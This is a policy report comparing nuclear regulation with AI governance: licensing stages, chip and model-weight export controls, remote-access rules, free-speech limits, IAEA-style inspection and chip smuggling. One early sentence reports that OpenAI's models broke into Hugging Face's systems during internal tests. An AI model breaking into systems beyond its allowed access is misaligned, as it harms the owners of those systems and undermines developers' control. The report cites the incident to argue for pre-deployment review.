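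AI developers also spend heavily before anyone can test the result. But before training, a regulator would have only the developer's plans, including how much compute it intends to use, and forecasts from smaller models. It could therefore rarely justify refusing a license because of the model's expected capabilities. It would be more useful for the regulator to require notice of the training run and check whether the company can protect the weights from theft.

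Waiting until public release is too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, before any release decision. The coalition letter calls for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of their internal risks, normally every three months, but a report might arrive long after a model had gained access to company systems. However, developers test many versions of a model during training, and requiring separate approval for each would halt research. A workable rule would require approval when a developer gives a highly capable model broad access to the internet or to the developer's own infrastructure.

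Reactor regulators also allow operation in stages. The NRC can license a new plant to run at up to 5 per cent of full power for testing before it approves normal operation. An AI developer could similarly start with a small group of vetted customers and get permission to add more as evidence accumulated. Thirty days of government access may be enough to run tests that officials have already prepared, but probably not to investigate a surprising result, so the regulator should be able to extend the limited stage. Publishing the model's weights needs the fullest review, because the developer cannot return to an earlier stage afterwards.

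## Restricting exports of chips, model weights and remote access

A domestic licence to release a model does not determine who abroad may buy chips to train a rival model, rent those chips remotely or obtain the weights. Nuclear exporters have faced similar choices since the 1950s. They control equipment and knowledge separately, and governments make many of the promises on buyers' behalf. American AI controls are newer, change more often and cover chips much more thoroughly than models.

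### How nuclear exports work

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group maintain two lists. One, the trigger list, covers nuclear material and items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactor vessels and centrifuge parts. Exporting any of these items requires IAEA safeguards. Since 1992, a buyer outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those at sites that receive none of the goods.

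The dual-use list covers industrial goods that could also help a weapons programme, such as precision machine tools and certain vacuum pumps. The suppliers adopted it in 1992, after learning that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its secret programme from ordinary manufacturers. The exporter's government considers the stated use and the risk of diversion before allowing a sale.

Neither list is legally binding. Each member applies the lists through its own law, and the group changes its rules only by consensus. In 2008 the members exempted India from the full-safeguards condition, although India had tested nuclear weapons and kept some of its sites closed to inspectors.

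A major American nuclear export needs a section 123 agreement, in which the partner government promises to keep the goods under safeguards, protect them from theft and never use them for explosives. The partner also needs American consent before it passes the goods to another country, or enriches or reprocesses American-supplied material. If a partner that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state tests a bomb, the United States can demand the goods back. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review a standard agreement, and can block it by passing a joint resolution.

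Companies then seek permission for particular transactions. The NRC licenses exports of reactors, major components and nuclear material under Part 110 of its regulations. It must first get the executive branch's judgement, through the State Department, on whether the export would harm American security. The Energy Department's Part 810 regulations control technology and assistance, which can include a design file, a training course or an engineer's advice. For most reactor work in approved countries, a company only has to report what it has done. Help with enrichment or reprocessing needs the Energy Secretary's specific permission.

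The NRC's independence can make a political decision more visible. In 1980 it refused to license fuel for India's Tarapur reactors because India would not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites. President Carter overruled the commission, as the law allowed, and a Senate attempt to stop him failed by two votes.

### Chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but almost the same processing speed for AI. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround by dropping the connection-speed test.

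BIS also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so its rules reach Nvidia chips from TSMC's plants in Taiwan. It measures a chip by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An Nvidia H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Export controls generally cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some chips with a lower TPP that pack a lot of processing into a small area.

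The Biden administration tried to extend these controls worldwide in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close allies would have had easy access to chips, while the Bureau of Industry and Security would have allocated most other countries about 50,000 H100-class chips each over three years. Some buyers in allied countries would also have had to promise not to rent the chips to users outside the allied group, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Industry and several foreign governments objected. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration formally withdrew the rule 18 months later.

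The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the current policy on sales of advanced chips to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to export these chips there. It now considers each application separately if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips do not.

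The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders and will not exceed half the volume of the same chip shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Several of these conditions protect the supply of chips to American companies, whereas nuclear export conditions focus much more on what the recipient might do with the goods.

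BIS still presumes that it will deny licences to sell the same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the agency's May guidance that a parent company's licence requirement also applies to its subsidiaries, wherever they operate. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. This makes little sense if the aim is to limit Chinese computing power, although BIS may find it easier to count sales to known sites in China.

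No body like the NRC insulates chip licensing from the White House. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster. The government also has a financial interest in approving sales, because it charges a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

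Congress may reverse part of this policy. The text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would further restrict China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it within days. Four days earlier, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A version of the act that a House committee approved in January would also have let Congress block individual chip licences, as it can with large arms sales.

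### Renting chips abroad

For years, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips it could not import by renting them in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the agency has narrowed that position without abandoning it.

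The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users.

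"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200 chips. If each chip sustains 40 per cent of roughly 10^15 operations per second, as in the earlier training example, a cluster of this size would take over ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but less than four months to repeat the training run for Kimi K2, which used about 3 × 10^24. The threshold is therefore low enough to affect developers of strong open-weight models as well as those at the frontier.

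A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from several places. The rule adds together computing power from data centres that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Computing power from separate, unconnected operators would be harder to count together. Dividing one training run among them would slow it down, but a developer could still use them for smaller experiments or to answer customers' questions.

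BIS also requires a licence if a data centre starts serving a covered company after the chips arrive, even if the centre's owner had no part in the original sale. This is the closest American chip rules come to the nuclear requirement for consent before retransfer. Centres that already served such companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the agency's claims about these existing arrangements contestable. BIS regulates the movement and use of the chips. A separate bill, which the House passed in January 2026, would give it explicit power over remote access itself. A clear statute would be easier to defend in court than a rule that treats a new rental contract as a transfer of hardware.

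Chinese companies can design a chip at home and pay a foreign factory to make it, so BIS had already told factories to presume that an advanced design was subject to control. The rule also removes some of the ways designers in restricted countries could overcome that presumption.

### A reactor pump and a chip cluster

Brazil has had a section 123 nuclear cooperation agreement since 1999, and in November it became one of five countries, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, for which BIS added a licence requirement for chips because of the risk of diversion.

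Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a primary coolant pump to the Brazilian utility that runs the Angra nuclear plant, and a server company wants to sell 8,000 H200 chips to a Brazilian-owned data centre.

| Step | Reactor coolant pump | Cluster of 8,000 H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the item | The pump is on the trigger list and counts as a major reactor component. | The chips exceed the TPP threshold. |
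| Find the agency | The manufacturer applies to the NRC under Part 110. | The server company applies to BIS. |
| Check the country | Brazil has a section 123 agreement. | Brazil needs no treaty, but the sale needs a licence. A centre with an American parent would be exempt if the exporter filed reports. |
| Obtain promises | Brazil's government confirms that the agreement will cover the pump. | The data centre identifies its owners and customers and says how it will use the chips. |
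| Review | The State Department gives the executive branch's view, then the NRC decides. The public can ask for a hearing. | BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. The application is confidential. |
| Send technical help | Engineers can normally work under a general Part 810 authorisation and report it. | BIS also controls the technology and software for advanced chips. |
| After delivery | International inspectors check the plant's nuclear material. Brazil needs American consent to pass on the pump. | No international inspector visits. The owner needs a licence before large-scale rental to a covered company. |

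The Brazilian government is responsible for the pump for as long as the agreement applies, but it has made no comparable commitment about the cluster. For the chips, BIS relies mainly on promises from companies, and its checks after delivery depend on the host country's cooperation. It has threatened import restrictions or tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

The pump also has only one practical use, in a reactor that inspectors already visit, while the data centre could serve a bank and a weapons designer on the same day. Under the remote-access rule, the data centre's owner could rent just under a tenth of the cluster to a covered Chinese company without another licence, whereas nuclear suppliers would not normally let a buyer pass on a tenth of a fuel shipment without permission.

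An AI version of a section 123 agreement could make host governments answerable for large clusters. The governments would promise to keep customer registers, allow visits and require consent before a major change of use. In return, their companies could import chips more quickly. Such agreements would suit large data centres better than small businesses, because officials could not negotiate over every server.

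### Why model weights are harder to control

The diffusion rule was also the first American attempt to control model weights as their own class of export. It added a classification number, ECCN 4E091, to BIS's list of controlled dual-use exports, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since a buyer could already download something as good. BIS removed the classification in November 2026. General bans on dealing with certain recipients or supporting weapons programmes may still apply to a private transfer, but no classification now covers frontier weights specifically.

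Even if enforced, the rule would have been difficult to apply because model weights are much easier to move than nuclear equipment. A coolant pump weighs many tonnes and leaves through a port, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

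A well-intentioned developer can also lose control of its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, described 38 ways to attack them and concluded that companies could not yet defend themselves against the most capable states. An export licence does not stop such an attack, but a government can require developers to protect weights as a condition of a domestic licence, much as the NRC requires guards and barriers at sites that hold bomb-grade uranium.

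Distillation lets a rival gain part of a model's ability without obtaining the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That would break Anthropic's terms of use, but most of the answers were probably ordinary text that a customer could lawfully receive abroad. Developers can limit distillation by checking identities and looking for unusual patterns of questions, but each check makes the product less convenient for legitimate customers.

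### Open weights as proliferation

American export rules generally exclude information that a company has published for anyone to use. A developer may therefore release weights worldwide, including in China, even when a private transfer to one Chinese laboratory might have needed permission. The diffusion rule kept this exclusion. Dropping it would have been hard, because officials cannot license each download of a file that thousands of websites can copy.

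The open release of model weights has a partial precedent in nuclear history. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, the United States and other countries published much of their knowledge of reactors, including the chemistry for separating plutonium from spent fuel. India used this process at its Trombay plant, which produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. But India also had to build the plant and obtain a reactor, whereas someone who downloads Kimi K2 can run it on 16 H200 chips, about a fiftieth of the remote-access threshold, without telling anyone.

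Supporters of open release argue that it lets outside researchers examine the model, hospitals keep patient data on their own computers, and businesses avoid depending on a few large developers. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open-weight models for danger instead of restricting them immediately, because it thought the evidence did not yet show that their added risk justified limits. Chinese developers now also release leading open-weight models, so an American ban would remove American competitors while leaving the Chinese models available.

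These arguments are strong for a model that adds little to what people can already download, but much weaker for one with a new ability to cause mass harm, since a single release would make that ability permanently available. Before allowing publication, a regulator should therefore compare a model's dangerous abilities with those of the best open-weight models, with protections removed from both. The diffusion rule made a similar comparison for exports, but it judged how powerful a model was by its training compute. A domestic rule also cannot stop a foreign release, so Washington would need an agreement with Beijing if China's developers were about to publish a model that could help start an epidemic.

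### Model answers as technical data

Export law already controls some of the information that a model might produce. The State Department restricts technical data about military equipment, and BIS restricts technology for dual-use goods. Both define the restricted information by what it can be used for. Instructions for building a missile guidance system are therefore subject to control whether they come from an engineer or a chatbot, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

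The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested models from four American developers with an expert who had classified military items for the State Department. It asked plain questions and did not try to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test did not establish that they were accurate. The test showed that a legal problem exists, but not how much the answers would help a foreign weapons programme.

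Just Security argues that a developer that hosts a model and gives a foreign user access is probably the exporter. A user in China cannot be the exporter because the user receives the information. Civil export violations carry strict liability, so a developer could be liable even if the user tricked the model. BIS's old view is that using software on an American server is not an export, but this offers developers little protection because it never covered a user who received controlled technology.

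Export law normally exempts public information, but the exemption may not cover a new answer that a model assembles from it. A reply to one customer does not become public just because anyone can open an account. A similar problem could arise under the Energy Department's Part 810 regulations when a model gives someone abroad detailed, unpublished advice on enrichment.

Developers cannot reliably check every answer their models give. An expert may need hours to classify a technical document, and the result may depend on the recipient's nationality, which a user can hide. Blocking every subject on the export lists would prevent much ordinary engineering. Just Security therefore proposes that agencies concentrate on the most dangerous fields and consider whether foreign models already give the same help. This is sensible, and agencies could make it more useful by telling developers which tests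 and safeguards would protect them from penalties.

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in California can count as an export to that person's country. This matters for AI developers because their internal models may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. Universities and defence companies handle this risk with written plans for access, training and record-keeping. AI companies could adapt these plans without excluding foreign researchers.

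### Secrecy and free speech

Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government required it. In 1940, American physicists withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher (2025) cite the episode in *Governing AI R&D* when discussing whether the government could classify AI research. AI developers already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons, which raises no constitutional problem because they do so voluntarily.

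The government tested its power to ban the publication of privately produced "restricted data" in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced together his account from interviews, visits and published material.

In March 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article because he thought the risk of spreading hydrogen bombs outweighed the harm of delay. The government dropped the case in September, after a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the magazine printed the article in its November issue. No appeals court ever ruled on the ban, and the judge was dealing with a weapon whose effects nobody doubted, so the case is weak support for secrecy about AI.

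Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. A paper on more efficient training would rarely meet that test, because its harm would depend on others using the method to build a model, finding a dangerous use for that model and getting past any later controls.

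Encryption cases are a closer comparison for software. In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, needed a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system violated the First Amendment when applied to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling.

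Other appeals courts agreed that source code can be speech, but allowed regulation of what the code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but noted that the code's practical effects matter when judges weigh a restriction. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted the program's function rather than the ideas it expressed.

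Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Weights are billions of numbers that direct a machine and that nobody can read as an argument, so Mark and Scher compare them to compiled code and doubt that the weights have the same protection.

The distinction is plausible but not settled. Researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a model's function is to produce language, so a judge could find that releasing weights is partly expressive but still not give it full protection. If the court followed *Corley*, the government would have to show that the restriction served an important interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. A rule covering only models that tests show can help with biological weapons would be more likely to survive than a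 ban on all large open-weight models.

Free-speech law could also affect the design of a domestic licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge and a burden of proof on the censor. The NRC's procedure puts that burden on the applicant. If courts treated the publication of weights as speech, they might strike down a licensing system copied from nuclear law unless Congress added these protections. Anthropic's draft bill would be easier to defend on this point because the government would have to persuade a judge.

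### Do chip controls slow rivals or speed up substitution?

Chinese developers' statements suggest that chip shortages matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that embargoes on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money. After BIS issued the remote-access rule, *The Business Times* (November 2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a company that wants a rule relaxed has reason to exaggerate its harm. But Chinese companies would have little reason to rent foreign chips if domestic ones met all their needs.

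China's domestic production also started from a low level. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and memory for AI chips is scarce. Controls on chipmaking machines may have a longer effect than controls on finished chips, because a factory needs years to replace a machine, while chip buyers only need to find another supplier.

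DeepSeek's V3 model is evidence for both sides of the debate over chip export controls. The company reported in December 2024 that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its engineers put great effort into working around the slow connections, so the restriction seems to have encouraged better methods, which DeepSeek then published. But DeepSeek's success also came partly from chips that a tighter rule would have stopped.

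The H200 policy was a rough test of whether renewed sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. In July, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that very few H200s had arrived. In August, Beijing was approving deliveries case by case while Chinese chips took over the market, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

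Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, but in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That is three times Kessler's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. At the rate assumed earlier, those chips could together perform 10^26 operations in about five days.

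Beijing was evidently willing to give up a great deal of computing power to build its own chip industry, which weakens the argument that the United States can prevent substitution by selling chips. China had been subsidising domestic chipmakers since well before 2022, so American controls cannot be the only cause of this policy. But they probably strengthened it by persuading Chinese officials and companies that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. The repeated changes in American rules since then must have reinforced that view.

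India's experience under nuclear controls suggests that restrictions can delay a country and also lead it to develop substitutes. After the 1974 test, foreign suppliers largely cut India off, and it developed its own series of heavy-water reactors. But India was short of uranium, and by 2008 many of those reactors were running far below capacity. In the late 1980s the United States also refused to sell India the supercomputer it wanted, partly for fear that it would help weapons designers. India set up a national computing centre, which produced its own machine in 1991. This ended India's complete dependence on foreign suppliers, although the country did not become a leading maker of computers.

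Chip controls are therefore easier to justify as a way to delay large-scale training for a few years than as a permanent barrier, and smuggling shortens that delay. The remote-access rule should soon provide better evidence. If Moonshot and its competitors keep releasing models at the same pace through 2027, they will have found enough chips elsewhere or learned to manage with fewer.

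## Detecting violations and enforcing the rules

Export bans and licence conditions matter only if somebody can detect when a company or government breaks them and can make it stop. Nuclear inspectors are good at noticing missing material at known sites but have been much worse at finding secret ones, and they have no power of their own over a government that defies them.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

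A country with a safeguards agreement tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, and inspectors check this much as auditors check a company's stock. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they count items such as fuel rods and containers of powder, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. They can then calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

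MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has some error. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's estimate.

Inspectors use seals, which break if someone opens a container, and cameras, which record anyone moving fuel in a spent-fuel store. They also compare each plant with the design its government submitted, as NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains, to confirm that nobody has misused the plant. In 2022 the IAEA had about 275 inspectors regularly working on site to cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Based on an annual tally from the American Nuclear Society, each site gets an average of about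 ten days of inspection a year.

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material before anyone could turn it into a bomb. According to definitions published by the NRC, this is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Making a weapon would take one to three months from the plutonium in spent fuel and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium, so inspectors check spent fuel more often. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the amounts for weapons-usable material are about eight times too high, and that a skilled designer would need only about 1 kilogram of plutonium.

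### Resident inspectors and penalties in the United States

The NRC has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites them as a precedent for auditors inside AI companies. The inspectors can walk into any part of the plant and see problems that the owner would leave out of a report. The NRC moves them after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to the staff.

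Resident inspectors do not always prevent serious damage. Davis-Besse had them while acid was eating through its reactor lid. The NRC later fined the owner $5.45 million, a record at the time, and the company paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two former workers of misleading the agency. Penalties for dealing in bomb material are much heavier. Anyone who trades plutonium without a licence faces up to ten years in prison, or life if they meant to harm the United States.

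If a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto either measure.

### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha. In other buildings on the same site, and at an undeclared plant at Tarmiya, Iraqi engineers were working on machines that used magnets to enrich uranium. The agency checked what countries declared and assumed that intelligence services would find anything else, but those services also missed much of the programme. Inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War, with help from a defector.

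The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and look for traces of undeclared work. Countries can still refuse it. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe how the agency then moved towards assessing a country's nuclear activities as a whole.

Abdul Qadeer Khan exploited a different weakness, which was that IAEA inspectors had nothing to count when the goods were centrifuge parts containing no uranium. He had brought centrifuge designs home to Pakistan from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It ordered parts from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia, and shipped many of them through Dubai. American and British intelligence exposed the trade, and in October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya. Pakistan pardoned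 Khan, and the Security Council later required every country to outlaw such trade.

In North Korea, inspectors found the violation early. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams, but samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. It refused to open two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the IAEA reported it to the Security Council, which merely urged it to comply. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years. North Korea then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

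North Korea expelled the inspectors again in 2009. Outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and earthquake sensors, according to Georgia Tech, and have lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. Once someone breaks the seals and removes the cameras, inspectors cannot be confident about what happened while they were away, even if they later return.

### How many chips should an inspector look for?

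An AI inspector would need an equivalent of the significant quantity. Suppose a treaty bans unapproved training runs above 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and sustains 40 per cent of that in training completes 4 × 10^14 a second, so:

chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × length of the run in seconds)

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives about 32,000 chips. The same run over nine months needs only about 11,000.

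| Length of run | Chips at 10^15 operations a second | Chips at 2.5 × 10^15, roughly Nvidia's Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,000 | 13,000 |
| 9 months | 11,000 | 4,300 |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 1,600 |

Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb no matter how long its owner waits, and plutonium doesn't become more powerful from year to year. The number of chips needed for a training run, however, depends on how long the run lasts and how fast the chips are. An inspector who looked only for clusters of 30,000 chips would miss the nine-month run, which uses fewer, and would miss even the 90-day run once faster chips reduced the number it needed.

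Regulators have already come close to making this mistake. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) notes that proposals often use a cluster capacity of 10^20 operations a second as a trigger. A cluster of 100,000 of the slower chips has that capacity and could finish the banned run in 29 days. A cluster a third of that size would fall below the trigger and could finish the same run in three months.

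Smaller clusters are also harder to detect. With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 chips of the older type might draw 45 megawatts, while 4,000 would draw less than 6, about as much as many ordinary data centres. If a developer takes two years over a run to keep it secret, competitors may have overtaken the model by the time it is ready. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate estimated earlier, two years from now a developer could match today's banned model by running about 1,600 Blackwell chips for 90 days.

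The threshold for inspection should therefore be total processing capacity, not the number of chips, and somebody has to lower it regularly. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute. Each reduction would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection, so the system would become more expensive and intrusive over time.

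### Tracking chips and data centres

The AI counterparts to nuclear inspection are at very different stages.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Unregistered chips and false owners | Proposed |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | What it computes, and for whom | Nvidia has deployed software |
| Data-centre inspection | The number and type of chips | The purpose of their work | BIS checks some exports; wider inspection is proposed |
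| Cloud providers' reports | Large customers and how much they use | Private clusters and split orders | Licences for some foreign customers; general reporting is proposed |
| Embedded examiners | Internal tests and security | Work the company hides elsewhere | Proposed |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Projects whose staff stay silent | Some legal protection exists |
| Research verification | Forbidden methods in declared work | Small secret experiments | Proposed |

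A chip registry would apply material accounting to processors. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose recording each chip's chain of custody from the factory onwards and requiring sellers to check their customers' identity. This is easier than accounting for plutonium in one respect, because chips can be counted individually and carry serial numbers, so the records should match the chips exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose having inspectors confirm that owners have scrapped their old chips, since a false report of disposal would be a simple way to hide a sale.

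Location checks rely on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server there in less than 26 milliseconds. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key, or another computer near the server could reply on its behalf. Nvidia released software for this purpose, Fleet Intelligence, in late 2025, but installing it was optional, so a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would make location checks a condition of export.

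Registries and location checks don't show who is using a chip over a network or what it is computing. An on-site inspector could learn a little more from the chip's power draw and memory use, which can help distinguish training a model from running one. Scher warns that most realistic rules would not draw such a clear line between permitted and forbidden work.

Cloud providers already know who rents their chips and for how long. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify foreign customers and report those training large models, but it had not completed the rule when President Biden left office. Such reports would resemble the ones banks file about suspicious payments, and customers could evade them in the same way, by dividing the work among several providers under different names.

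### Chip smuggling and its penalties

In May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first such acknowledgement.

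Huang (2026) said in his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. He also said that he himself did not think this of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that press reports had linked to possible diversion. Export rules set a stricter standard, treating a seller as knowing about a diversion if it was aware of a high probability of one and deliberately avoided finding out. Mollman reported that Huang maintained at the hearing that Nvidia had complied with these rules.

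House investigators had questioned Huang in private two days before the hearing. They counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Legal caution may account for many of these answers, but they also illustrate the weakness of the government's reliance on the seller to know where its products end up. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

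Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips had reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s in a few large clusters, they could support four of the 90-day training runs in the example at once, but many are probably scattered among small buyers.

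Prosecutors have uncovered only part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand. That sum would buy about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. They alleged that the conspirators set out thousands of dummy servers for auditors to count. If that is true, counting servers is not enough to verify what a data centre holds. Inspectors also have to switch the machines on and query the chips inside them.

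BIS has few people to do this. In 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million for all its work on dual-use goods, and a single export control officer posted to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer's territory includes Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, named in his opening statement as places where Chinese developers reportedly use American chips remotely (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

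The law allows severe penalties. A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over shipments to China's largest chipmaker.

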